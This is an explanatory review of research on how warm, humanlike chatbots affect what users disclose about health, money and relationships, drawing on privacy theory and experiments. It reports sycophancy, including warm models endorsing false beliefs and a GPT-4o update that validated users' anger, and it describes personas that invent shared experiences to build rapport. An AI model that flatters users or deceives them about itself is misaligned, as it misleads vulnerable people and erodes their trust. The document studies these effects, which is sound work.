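# Warm Conversational AI and the Sensitive Information Its Users Disclose

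## What counts as sensitive disclosure and what makes a chatbot warm

Chatbots are programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their makers present them as general assistants for search, writing and work. Other companies sell companion chatbots, mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. People tell both kinds about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and both tend to reply with sympathy. Psychologists and computer scientists have asked whether this sympathy leads people to reveal more than they otherwise would. Lawyers and regulators worry that a company holds the conversation after it ends.

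In a hypothetical example, a woman using a free chatbot types, "I have bipolar disorder, I've stopped taking my medication, I'm two months behind on rent, and I haven't told my wife."

### What she has disclosed

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal information about oneself. Psychologists describe it by breadth (how many areas of life a person discloses) and depth (how intimate the disclosures are). The terms come from social penetration theory, a 1970s account of how relationships develop. Her message has breadth because it touches health, money and marriage, and depth because she has kept at least part of it from the person she lives with. An hour's chat about films, holidays and a new job would have breadth but hardly any depth. An experiment that counts words or topics can therefore report more disclosure when nobody has revealed anything they would mind a stranger knowing.

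European data protection law gives its strictest protection to a fixed list of "special categories" of data, which includes health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions. The list covers a chatbot user's diagnosis but not her rent arrears, although plenty of people would sooner admit to an illness than to a debt, and a landlord or lender could make more use of knowing about the debt. A looser test, which fits ordinary usage better, is whether she could lose a job, a home, a relationship or her standing with others if the information reached the wrong person.

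She volunteered everything in the message. If she had only wanted help with a letter to her landlord, and the chatbot had asked what had gone wrong, she might have disclosed the diagnosis in her answer. A system can also use inference, which means deriving facts the user never stated from things she did state. She never wrote that she is a lesbian or bisexual, but "my wife", together with anything that marks her as a woman, makes that an easy guess, and sexual orientation is on the European list. A system could also infer that she is at risk of a relapse, that she may face eviction, or that she would welcome an offer of credit. Inferences can be wrong, partly because messages can be ambiguous. Hers doesn't make clear whether she is hiding the medication from her wife, or the rent, or both.

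The user chooses what to volunteer and can decline to answer a question, but she has little control over what a system infers. Her wife, whom the message also mentions, has had no say in any of this.

### How many people do this

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people, found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026 and 24% used them daily. One in five adults had used them for medical advice, one in ten for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

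Roughly a fifth to a third of American adults use AI chatbots for health information, depending on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that, as of June, 34% of adults had used a chatbot for at least one of eight specific reasons, such as making sense of lab results or working out what causes a symptom. It also found that 18% of adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, asked about regular use and found that 29% of adults turn to AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

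The companies' own counts are far larger because they cover users worldwide. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that at the start of the year, more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concerned healthcare and more than 40 million people sent one every day. Weekly users with health questions grew from 230 million in January to over 300 million in July, according to the OpenAI figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. These figures count everyone who asks about health, including people who disclose almost nothing about themselves, such as someone who asks what a normal blood pressure is.

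The best survey figure on money comes from Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, an analysis of a Gallup study. Of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year, 18% had sought it from AI tools. Only three-quarters of adults had sought guidance from any source, so the share of all adults is nearer 13 or 14%. AI use was somewhat higher among guidance-seekers under financial stress (21%) than among those Gallup classed as financially fulfilled (15%), so the woman with the rent arrears is in the group more likely to use it. Worldwide, more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans, by OpenAI's own count in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026).

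That announcement also introduced a way to disclose information without typing it. Users in the United States can connect their bank accounts, which gives ChatGPT access to their balances, transactions and debts. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the same arrangement for medical records and Apple Health data. Someone who connects an account has volunteered the information in a legal sense, but may not remember much of what is in it.

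Emotional use is the hardest to measure. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) put it at 27% of US adults who use the internet, while Pew put it at 10% of all adults. Elon's category is broader and includes many social and personal uses, such as chatting with AI out of boredom. When the centre questioned 1,000 of these users, 39% said they occasionally tell AI things they would not tell other people. Together, the two shares suggest that about one online adult in ten has done roughly what the woman in the example did. Younger people may do it more. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a RAND study in *JAMA Pediatrics* in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought help from chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of them had told no one.

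### Warm tone and what gets mixed up with it

A chatbot behaves warmly when it expresses care, validation and interest in the user, whatever causes it to do so. For example, a reply to the woman's message has a warm tone if it opens by acknowledging that her situation sounds exhausting and that her silence at home makes sense, even if the reply is only plain text on a white screen.

Anthropomorphism is designing a system to seem human, for example by giving a chatbot a name, a photograph, a voice, and a remark about its own bad week. The word also covers a user's treating the system as human. Anthropomorphic design often accompanies warmth but doesn't require it. An airline's booking assistant can have a face and a first name and still be curt.

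Asking personal questions is also distinct from warmth. "When did you last take it?" draws out a new fact, but a clinic's intake form asks the same thing in impersonal language. Memory, which doesn't require warm language either, is a feature that saves facts about a user from past conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. When the woman asks for cheap dinner recipes three weeks later, the service supplies the model with the fact that she is behind on rent. OpenAI's finance feature works similarly. If a user mentions a loan she still owes her parents, ChatGPT can save it among her "financial memories" for later conversations about money.

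Companion chatbots commonly combine all four, and researchers have not always separated them. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the cues from which people perceive empathy into identity cues (a name, an avatar, a gender), verbal cues such as acknowledging the user's feelings, and nonverbal cues such as emoticons. This list includes both anthropomorphism, such as a name, and warmth, such as acknowledging feelings. If an experimenter compares a sympathetic, named, inquisitive chatbot with a plain one and gets more disclosure from the first, nobody can tell which feature caused the increase. The remedy depends on the cause. If the questions are responsible, for example, a company could remove them and keep the sympathy.

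Some evidence suggests that users distinguish a chatbot's warmth from its human-likeness. Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American chatbot users, recruited in the summer of 2025, about what empathy from an AI meant to them. The interviewees described empathy as understanding, resonating (sharing the feeling), caring, expressing and helping. Most thought resonating and caring were essential to human empathy but absent from AI empathy. Yet they reported that the chatbot's detailed understanding of their situation, and its usefulness, led them to share more sensitive information than they otherwise would have.

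Self-reports from 21 people can show that this happens but not how often, and the study included only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot. In the larger Elon sample, 43% agreed that AI understands them as a person and 36% that it cares about their well-being. The interviews would not have suggested that so many users believe AI cares about them. Psychologists use the term "perceived responsiveness" for a person's sense that the other party understands, validates and cares about them, and chatbot users seem to perceive understanding more readily than care.

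### How a model becomes warm

A language model that has had only its initial training has no consistent conversational style. It can continue an insult as fluently as a sympathetic letter. Developers give it a consistent style afterwards, mostly by three methods.

In preference training, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they like better. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that predicts those choices. It usually takes the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B to be 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), so a reply that scores one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. If raters choose the reply that acknowledges distress 73% of the time, other things being equal, acknowledging distress adds about one point to a reply's score, and the chatbot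 will come to do it more often even if nobody at the company intended to make it warm.

Supervised fine-tuning is more direct. Developers train the model further on sample replies in the manner they want. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, describe an experiment that used this method to make warmer versions of five models, including GPT-4o, and compared each with its original on more than 400,000 responses. The warm versions made between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes on matters such as medical advice and conspiracy claims. They also went along with a user's false belief about 40 per cent more often, and the tendency was strongest when the user sounded upset or vulnerable. Versions trained to sound colder were as accurate as the originals, so retraining for tone does not by itself reduce accuracy. The experiment did not test whether warmth elicits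 disclosure, but its results are relevant to the woman in the example, who is upset, has stopped her medication, and may believe she no longer needs it.

Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the facts. This fault can accompany warmth, but a chatbot can have either one without the other. According to Cao and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o, released under the same name, had begun validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger in ways the company had not intended.

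The easiest method is the system prompt, a set of written instructions that a service's operator places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. It leaves the model unchanged. One operator can instruct a model to be brief and formal with a bank's customers, while another instructs the same model to play an affectionate partner. Either operator can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon.

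### The same sentence in a doctor's office

If the woman had said the same sentence to her doctor instead, the doctor would have written it down, and might have told a psychiatrist and sent a prescription to a pharmacist. Several people would then know something she has not told her wife, but few people would call this a violation of her privacy. Nearly everyone would call it a violation if the doctor passed the sentence to a company that sells loans.

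In the 2000s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy on cases like this, which she called contextual integrity. On her account, privacy is violated when information flows against the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, so privacy is not the same as secrecy or control over information. A description of a flow must specify who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes (in confidence, for instance, or under a legal duty to report). Changing any of these can make a proper flow improper.

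When she types the sentence into a chatbot, the subject, the sender and the type of information stay the same, but the recipient is now a company, and its policies and the law set the terms. The theory has some trouble determining whether this is a violation, because it takes its norms from established settings, and a chatbot belongs to several at once. People use it as a search engine, a diary, a clinic and a friend. Users have no shared expectation either. Among Americans who use chatbots for health, Pew Research Center found 29% extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too comfortable or not comfortable at all.

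On Nissenbaum's approach, the woman's acceptance of the terms of service does not settle the matter, because clicking on a document that few people read does not create a shared norm. To be justified, a new practice must also serve the purposes of the setting (in medicine, getting people well) at least as well as the old one did. Apart from any effect on how much people say, a chatbot's warmth can also affect what they assume about privacy. A reply in the manner of a good doctor or a close friend may lead the woman to expect a doctor's or a friend's discretion, though its tone does not limit where her message goes.

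### Where her message can go

Only one destination is unavoidable, because the model has to process the message in order to answer it. The rest depend on the service, its settings and events outside the user's control, and the message can reach several of them at once:

- the model's context, meaning the text that the model works from when it produces a reply;
- the log, the provider's stored copy of the conversation;
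- memory, where a short version such as "has bipolar disorder" can outlast the conversation it came from;
- human reviewers, who may be the provider's staff or contractors;
- training data for later models;
- the advertising system, if the service carries ads;
- third parties, among them courts, business partners, thieves, and whoever buys the company.

An inference can be sent to most of these places without the words it was based on. For example, a record can list her as married to a woman, or short of money, without including the sentence she typed.

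## Why people confide in machines

The woman with bipolar disorder told a chatbot something she had kept from her wife. Most of the psychology of self-disclosure would not predict this, because it began as an explanation of how friends and couples grow close, a process in which people share secrets late. Researchers have since used its ideas to explain what people tell machines, with mixed success.

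### How people come to confide in each other

The American psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out social penetration theory in a 1973 book. They pictured a personality as an onion, with tastes and opinions in the outer layers and fears, shame and a person's view of herself near the core. As two people get to know each other, breadth grows quickly and depth slowly. Altman and Taylor divided the process into four stages:

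- orientation, in which strangers exchange polite remarks and safe facts;
- exploratory affective exchange, in which acquaintances begin to give their real opinions on a few topics;
- affective exchange, in which close friends and couples talk freely about private matters, and quarrel about them;
- stable exchange, which few relationships reach, in which each person can largely predict what the other thinks and feels.

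People decide how much to disclose by weighing the benefits against the harms. After each disclosure, they compare the good it did (relief, sympathy, useful advice) with the harm (embarrassment, gossip, a more distant friendship) and guess how the next one will go. With a stranger the guess is usually unfavourable, so people hold back. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) discusses a well-known exception, in which people tell a stranger on a train what they have kept from their friends. The same weighing explains this, since the stranger will get off the train and knows nobody who matters to them. A chatbot could resemble the friend or the stranger, and many of the experiments in effect test which.

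People also usually respond to a disclosure with one of similar depth. In 1994 Nancy Collins and Lynn Carol Miller pooled the research on disclosure and liking and found that people like those who disclose to them, disclose more to people they already like, and come to like someone more after disclosing to that person. The last effect requires very little of the listener, so it could in principle occur with a machine.

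In the model of intimacy that Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed in 1988, one person discloses something, another responds, and the first interprets the response. If she perceives the listener as responsive, she feels closer to them and is likely to disclose more. Otherwise, the disclosure may not bring the two closer. Because the effect depends on her interpretation, a sympathetic reply can make her feel closer even if the listener feels no sympathy.

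Researchers who study consumers and information systems describe the weighing of rewards and costs as a privacy calculus: a person discloses when she expects the benefit to exceed the cost. For someone talking to a chatbot, it helps to split the cost in two:

B > p₁C₁ + p₂C₂

Here B is what she expects to gain from the conversation. The chance that the listener will think less of her is p₁, and C₁ is how much that would hurt. The chance that the information later reaches somebody else, such as a lender, is p₂, and C₂ is the harm that would follow. Nobody does this sum before typing, and people are probably especially bad at estimating p₂. A machine is unusual because it can bring p₁ close to zero without lowering p₂, which depends on what the company stores and shares and may well be higher than it would be with a forgetful friend.

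### Two accounts of disclosure to machines

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, at Stanford University, reported a series of experiments in which people treated computers much as they treat each other. Participants rated a computer's performance more kindly when they typed their ratings into that computer than when they used a different one, although they denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. Reeves and Nass concluded that people apply social rules, without thinking, to anything that gives a few social cues. On this social-rules account, reciprocity, liking and responsiveness carry over to machines. People should therefore disclose more to a machine that gives more social cues because it is warmer or more humanlike.

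The rival no-judgment account, which is at least as old, is that people speak freely to a machine because it cannot think badly of them. Doctors began to experiment with computer interviews decades ago. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues cite a 1973 example in which people gave more honest answers about suicidal thoughts to a computer than in a traditional assessment. They also cite a 1996 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), which found that people disclose more personal information in computer-administered assessments than in traditional ones, especially when the information is illegal, unethical or stigmatised. If the no-judgment account is right, a human face or name should make people hold back, because it reminds them of being judged.

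Both accounts can explain why people tell machines a great deal, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes the conditions. The table lists each account's predictions.

| What the experimenter changes | Social-rules account | No-judgment account |
|---|---|---|
| Tells people that the listener is a machine | About the same disclosure, or less | More disclosure |
| Gives the machine a face or a human name | More | Less |
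| Has the machine disclose something first | More | No particular effect |
| Presents the machine as a companion that remembers | More, at least in time | Less |
| Moves from harmless topics to shameful ones | No particular effect | A bigger advantage for the machine |

Warmth is missing from the table because the accounts don't clearly disagree about it. A reply can be kind without seeming to come from anybody. In the terms of the privacy calculus, kindness raises B, while the disagreement is about whether humanlikeness also raises p₁. (Experiments that vary only the warmth of a language model are a separate and more recent line of work.)

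### Experiments before today's chatbots

One of the best-known results supporting the social-rules account came from a machine with hardly any human features. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) had a desktop computer interview people through on-screen text. In one version, the computer offered a fact about itself before each question. Before asking about their biggest disappointment in life, for instance, it explained that most users never needed its full speed, so it rarely reached its potential. People were more likely to reveal intimate information when the computer had "disclosed" something first, and when the questions moved gradually from harmless matters to intimate ones. Neither technique requires a warm tone. A second experiment in the paper found that an exchange of intimate information can affect how consumers behave in later interactions.

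Other researchers found reciprocity with more elaborate machines. *People Like Virtual Counselors That Highly Disclose About Themselves* reports that users revealed moderately personal information more often to animated counsellors that disclosed a lot about themselves than to counsellors that disclosed little or nothing. In 2020 Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts. They had 47 people talk to a chatbot for three weeks, in three groups whose chatbots disclosed nothing, a little or a lot during small talk. All the chatbots asked the same sensitive questions. People whose chatbot disclosed a lot gave deeper answers throughout the three weeks.

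The main evidence for the no-judgment account comes from a 2014 study at the University of Southern California. Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 people through Craigslist to be interviewed aloud by an animated woman on a screen, in the way people are screened for mental illness. She started with easy questions, such as where they came from, then asked about symptoms and ended on a more cheerful topic. She nodded, asked follow-up questions and said she was sorry to hear bad news. The researchers told half of the participants that she ran on artificial intelligence, and the others that a colleague in another room was controlling her and could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, a hidden operator controlled her in some sessions and software did in the rest.

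People who believed she was automated reported less fear of being judged, scoring 16.5 on a questionnaire against 18.6 for those who believed the colleague controlled her. They were also less inclined to present themselves in a flattering light, a habit known as impression management. Neither measure depended on who actually controlled her. One participant who knew about the listeners complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

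The effects are modest. The paper reports a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and test statistic imply about 0.4, close to the 0.37 it reports for impression management. The researchers also excluded more than a third of their recruits, including everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked what controlled the interviewer. Excluding people who didn't believe the story makes sense, but the two remaining groups may have differed from the start. The fear questionnaire also didn't measure disclosure. The fuller journal version of the study, by Gale Lucas and colleagues, partly fills this gap. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025), human observers rated people who believed the interviewer was automated as more willing to disclose, and face-reading software detected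 more sadness in their expressions.

Both groups in this study talked to the same sympathetic interviewer, so it offers no evidence that people prefer a cold machine. It isolates the effect of believing that a person is watching. If that belief holds people back, those who fear judgment most should gain most from talking to a machine. Some evidence supports this. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* (2010) concludes that animated interviewers can get socially anxious people to disclose more than human interviewers can.

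Other experiments compared machines with real human listeners. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) describes three laboratory studies, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, in which everyone answered questions from a person, a small humanoid robot and a Google smart speaker. A hidden operator ran the two devices from a script. The questions covered student finances, work, family relationships and, in the largest study, physical and mental health. Across the 606 answers, people disclosed more to the person than to either device. This result fits poorly with the no-judgment account, though people discuss most of these topics quite openly anyway.

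In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeffrey Hancock and Adam Miner studied how disclosure affects the person who discloses. They had 98 people chat with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a human, but a human wrote all the replies. Some participants talked about their feelings and others about facts. Talking about feelings helped people more than talking about facts, and it helped them as much when they thought their partner was a chatbot. This suggests that perceived responsiveness does not require a listener who really cares. Because a person wrote the replies, the experiment could not show that a chatbot of 2018 could produce them.

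In a 2021 study, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis had 118 people hold seven conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot whose replies came from hand-written rules. Disclosure and liking fell from one conversation to the next, although social penetration theory predicts that they should rise, and few people felt anything like friendship. In conversations of this kind, the chatbot asks most of the questions and the person does most of the disclosing, so the exchange is hardly reciprocal. Mitsuku's replies also became predictable after a while. By the theory's reasoning about rewards and costs, people had little reason to continue.

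Marita Skjuve and colleagues found something closer to friendship among users of Replika, a companion chatbot. In interviews published in 2021, 18 users said they started out of curiosity and came to trust the chatbot, often quite soon, because they found it accepting and non-judgmental. These users had chosen Replika and stayed with it, whereas Croes and Antheunis had recruited their participants for a study. A later study by Skjuve's group followed 28 users for 12 weeks, and its results fitted Altman and Taylor's theory less well. Users discussed a wide range of topics, but the range could shrink as the relationship matured, and the conversations did not reliably become deeper. The theory's early stages exist because it takes time to find out whether another person is safe to talk to, so someone who thinks a chatbot is safe from the start can skip them.

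### The conflict in newer experiments

Chatbots that run on large language models write much better replies than Mitsuku did, and several recent studies have retested the same predictions. The simplest studies vary only what people think they are talking to.

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots with the same script. The researchers called one "Chatbot D12" and introduced the other as a research assistant named Sam. People wrote more to Sam, felt that they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting, although most of them suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Reeves and Nass would have expected this. Yet people used more emotional language with D12 and rated it slightly friendlier. The sample was small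 and the questions covered fairly neutral topics, such as work and personal goals, so neither result is very secure.

A much larger German study had similar results. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) used a standard procedure for making strangers feel close, in which two people take turns answering increasingly personal questions. The 492 student participants answered each question and then read an answer supposedly from a live partner. Other students had written some of these answers in advance, and Google's PaLM 2 model had written the rest while posing as students.

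In the part of the study on labels, people read the same answers whether the researchers had told them that their partner was a human or an AI. Those who thought it was an AI felt less close to the partner and wrote answers about 8% shorter, averaging 182 words against 198. But their answers contained the same proportion of self-disclosing words, so by this measure they were just as personal. The measure is crude, because the software counts pronouns such as "I" and "my", emotion words, and words about social life. A sentence that reveals little, such as "My friends and I love pizza", would score well.

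Kleinert and colleagues also found reciprocity. PaLM 2's answers to the more personal questions scored higher on self-disclosure than the real students' answers, and people who read the model's answers disclosed slightly more in return, but only if they thought a human had written them. The correlation between a partner's disclosure and a participant's own was weak (0.18) and was based on 12 sets of partner answers. The researchers suggest that a model can disclose more because it doesn't face the risks that, in social penetration theory, people weigh against the rewards of being open.

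Developers can exploit this by giving a chatbot a life story that matches the user's. Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, built a system that first asks people about a worry related to work, then adopts the character of someone who has been through the same thing. It might say it felt overwhelmed at its own job a few years ago. Among 170 people, this character produced more rapport than either a chatbot with no character or one that made only generic remarks such as "I've felt that too". The researchers measured rapport but not how much people went on to disclose. However, the system needed a disclosure before it could invent a matching past, and it asked questions until it had enough information.

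*Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Schlögl, 2023) summarises an experiment by Anna Stock, Stephan Schlögl and Aleksander Groth that tested the two accounts against each other. They randomly assigned 178 people to a chatbot that appeared as a stylised photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or a plain circle. People gave longer and deeper answers to the chatbot with the photo, most of all when it asked about their greatest fears. The no-judgment account predicts the opposite, particularly for a question about fears. People also left questions blank or dodged them more often with the robot than with the photo, 15% against 10%, but those percentages represent only about ten people and six people.

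A chatbot's conversational style may affect disclosure more than its appearance does. *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* varied the two separately and reported that a humanlike style had positive effects on people's tendency to disclose. That tendency is not quite the same as actual disclosure, and Zhang and Zhu (2026) show why the difference matters in *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*. Earlier studies had found that humanlike design increases trust and reduces privacy concerns, which makes people more willing to share. Zhang and Zhu recorded what 222 people actually shared with chatbots online.

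The experiment did not support this simple chain. Humanlike design could make the chatbot feel socially closer, but it could also trigger the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost human. Trust did not necessarily lead to disclosure. Privacy concerns did reduce disclosure, but less so when the information was highly sensitive. That last result is surprising, because people have more to lose by disclosing sensitive information. One possible explanation is that people with something serious to discuss also have more to gain from discussing it. Another is that so few people share very sensitive facts with an experimenter's chatbot that worried people could hardly share less. The experiment's main results fit either explanation.

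### Strangers and companions

The experiment by Cox and colleagues comes closest to testing the stranger-on-the-train idea. They recruited 127 Americans online to talk with a chatbot for a few minutes on each of two days. The chatbot introduced itself to about half of them as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation and so would not judge them. It introduced itself to the others as a friendly companion that would remember and get to know them, and on the second day it displayed the previous day's chat. The chatbot asked both groups the same questions, about loneliness and broken relationships on one day and about books, music and cooking on the other. Half of the people got the painful questions first.

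When the chatbot started with the painful questions, people were more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion (just over 5.9 out of 7, against 5.2). Starting with a single short chat about books and cooking removed that difference, and people then enjoyed the talk about loneliness more with the companion (5.7 against 4.8). Social penetration theory predicts this pattern fairly well. Several participants said the companion felt intrusive when it began with loneliness, but not when it had already asked about music.

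None of this had a statistically significant effect on how much people wrote. They wrote about 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion. People who thought chatbots were more intelligent felt closer to theirs and enjoyed it more, but wrote less. Closeness, comfort and the amount people write evidently don't have to increase together, which is a reason to be wary of any study that measures one of them and draws conclusions about another.

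A detail of the method also bears on p₂. The "stranger" told people that it would not remember what they shared, but the researchers logged every message from both groups to count words and fix technical faults. They did not read the messages, and an ethics board had approved the study. Still, the people who felt most comfortable were relying on a statement about storage that was not true of the system as a whole, and they could not check it.

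### The pooled evidence

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest meta-analysis so far of experiments comparing people's responses to a human partner and to an artificial one that performed equally well. Nine of these studies, with 21 separate results, measured self-disclosure.

The average difference was almost nil, at 0.025 standard deviations in favour of the machine. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.16 to 0.21, which is consistent with a small difference in either direction but not a large one. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about 11 to 1.

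If people responded to machines exactly as they do to each other, as a strict version of the social-rules account holds, we would expect this zero difference. But other results in the same meta-analysis do not fit that account. People found the artificial partners less likeable (by 0.35 standard deviations) and less competent, and behaved less generously towards them. If disclosure depended mainly on liking, as it often does between people, they should have told the machines less, so perhaps something else offset the effect of liking them less.

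In *Digital confessions*, a 2024 experiment, 286 people confided in either a human or a chatbot, and rated their disclosures as equally intimate in both cases. They feared judgment less with the chatbot but trusted the human more. These differences may have offset each other, but the study did not establish this. Of the explanations it tested, only perceived anonymity had a direct effect on how intimate the disclosures were, while trust and fear of judgment did not.

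The average also covers studies published between 2003 and 2024, most of them before people could converse fluently with a language model. It compares machines with people, and provides little evidence about whether people disclose more to one machine than another because it is warmer or looks more human.

### When each account holds

Much of the conflict between the studies comes from treating a humanlike machine and a human listener as the same thing. The people who held back from Gratch and colleagues' interviewer believed that a real colleague was watching them from another room, which raises p₁. The people who wrote at length about their fears saw a picture of a woman but knew they were using a chatbot. The picture adds a social cue but leaves p₁ close to zero. If this is right, a company can give a chatbot a face, a name and a sympathetic manner without making users guarded, as long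 as they are confident no person is listening. No single experiment has varied the face and the hidden listener separately, so this is only a possible way to reconcile the studies.

Some of the remaining disagreement between experiments comes from what they measure. Experiments that count words tend to favour the human, or a chatbot that people take for a human. But people write longer replies to a human partly out of courtesy, and a longer reply may not reveal more. Experiments that ask about fear or comfort tend to favour the machine. The social-rules account seems to better explain how much effort people put into a conversation, while the no-judgment account seems to better explain how safe they feel in it.

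The no-judgment account should also work best when people have something they could be judged for. Its strongest support comes from stigmatised subjects, clinical interviews and socially anxious people, with much less from conversations about work and hobbies. The answers about greatest fears are the main exception. The account probably holds less well over time. In the Cox experiment, its advantage disappeared after a friendly first chat. Gratch and colleagues mention earlier work in which people who talked repeatedly to an animated character became more concerned with making a good impression, while people who used a text system became less concerned. People may start to care about the opinion of a character they meet every day.

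The two accounts may explain the deepest disclosures best in combination. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) found the strongest tendency towards deep disclosure among people who saw generative AI as clearly non-human but similar to themselves in how it followed a line of thought. The paper describes this combination as feeling understood without being evaluated. Similarly, the people Cao and colleagues interviewed did not believe that the chatbot cared, but shared more because it grasped their situation. The 2026 finding is a correlation, and the effect could run the other way, since people may decide that a chatbot thinks as they do after confiding in it. If the combined explanation is correct, the woman in the example could tell the chatbot about her medication without mistaking it for a friend, because its replies made sense of her situation and she expected no disapproval.

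## Experiments on warmth, personal questions and memory

Several groups have recently tried to separate the effects of warmth, personal questions, memory and repeated use on what people tell large language model chatbots. The largest experiment varied tone, topic and memory together, but measured how comfortable people felt about disclosing rather than what they disclosed. Two others counted disclosures in conversation logs, but each varied fewer factors.

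### Warm tone

Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, changed a chatbot's manner by rewriting its hidden instructions. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first of their two experiments, in which 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes about anything they liked. One version of the chatbot was warm, empathetic and humanlike, another kept to facts and avoided emotional language, and a third used the model's default style. People felt closer to the warm version, found it more empathetic and more human, and felt a greater sense of belonging afterward. They rated the default version much like the factual one.

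In the second experiment, with 158 people, the chatbot also asked either small-talk questions or more personal ones, which the researchers adapted from an exercise for making strangers feel close. It replied in either the warm or the factual style. The personal questions led people to disclose more about themselves. People who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and people who found it more responsive felt closer to it.

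According to the abstract, the warm tone affected closeness, perceived empathy and human-likeness, while the questions increased disclosure. The abstract does not mention whether tone changed how much people disclosed. The study is therefore good evidence that warmth makes people feel close to a chatbot, but not that it makes them reveal more.

The evidence that disclosure leads to closeness is also weaker than the evidence for the effect of the questions. The researchers assigned the questions at random, but each person decided how much to disclose, and someone who opens up easily may find almost any listener responsive. Even if disclosure does lead to closeness, a kind reply comes after the disclosure it answers, so it can't have caused it. It could encourage later disclosures, but these participants had only one short conversation.

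Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for a month and varied warmth by degrees. Their method did not rely on written instructions. While a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, and researchers can find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. This team found a direction for "relationship-seeking" behaviour in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and added a chosen amount of it:

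h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's usual internal state, v is the direction, and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. At +1 it tries hard to befriend the user, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The team built five versions across this range. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the median 2025 model behaved like their own at a dose of about 0.28, which is mildly warm.

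In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly chose whether each person would discuss personal and emotional topics or British policy debates, and whether the model could see that person's earlier chats. Each week, participants rated from 0 to 100 how comfortable they felt sharing personal information with the AI.

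The relationship-seeking versions raised ratings of comfort with disclosing by 2.47 points compared with the cold ones, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.040 after correcting for the number of outcomes tested). They raised people's sense that the AI understood them by 10.34 points, about four times as much. Emotional topics raised comfort with disclosing by 6.66 points, more than twice as much as warmth did.

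Comfort was high in every group, averaging 68.2 out of 100, while the trial's other measures of attachment averaged between 41.9 and 49.5. Attachment peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking versions rather than the most relationship-seeking ones.

The "relationship-seeking" versions were also more than warm. They joked, claimed to have had personal experiences, and disclosed more about themselves over time, so kind wording may account for only part of the 2.47 points. People can feel more comfortable without saying more, as in the experiment by Cox and colleagues.

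Earlier studies differ on which tone encourages disclosure. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites one in which people disclosed more to empathetic language-model chatbots than to factual ones. Cox and colleagues cite another in which a more formal style seemed to encourage disclosure in healthcare. Both could be right, since someone listing symptoms may want a competent, businesslike chatbot, while someone who has just been bereaved probably doesn't.

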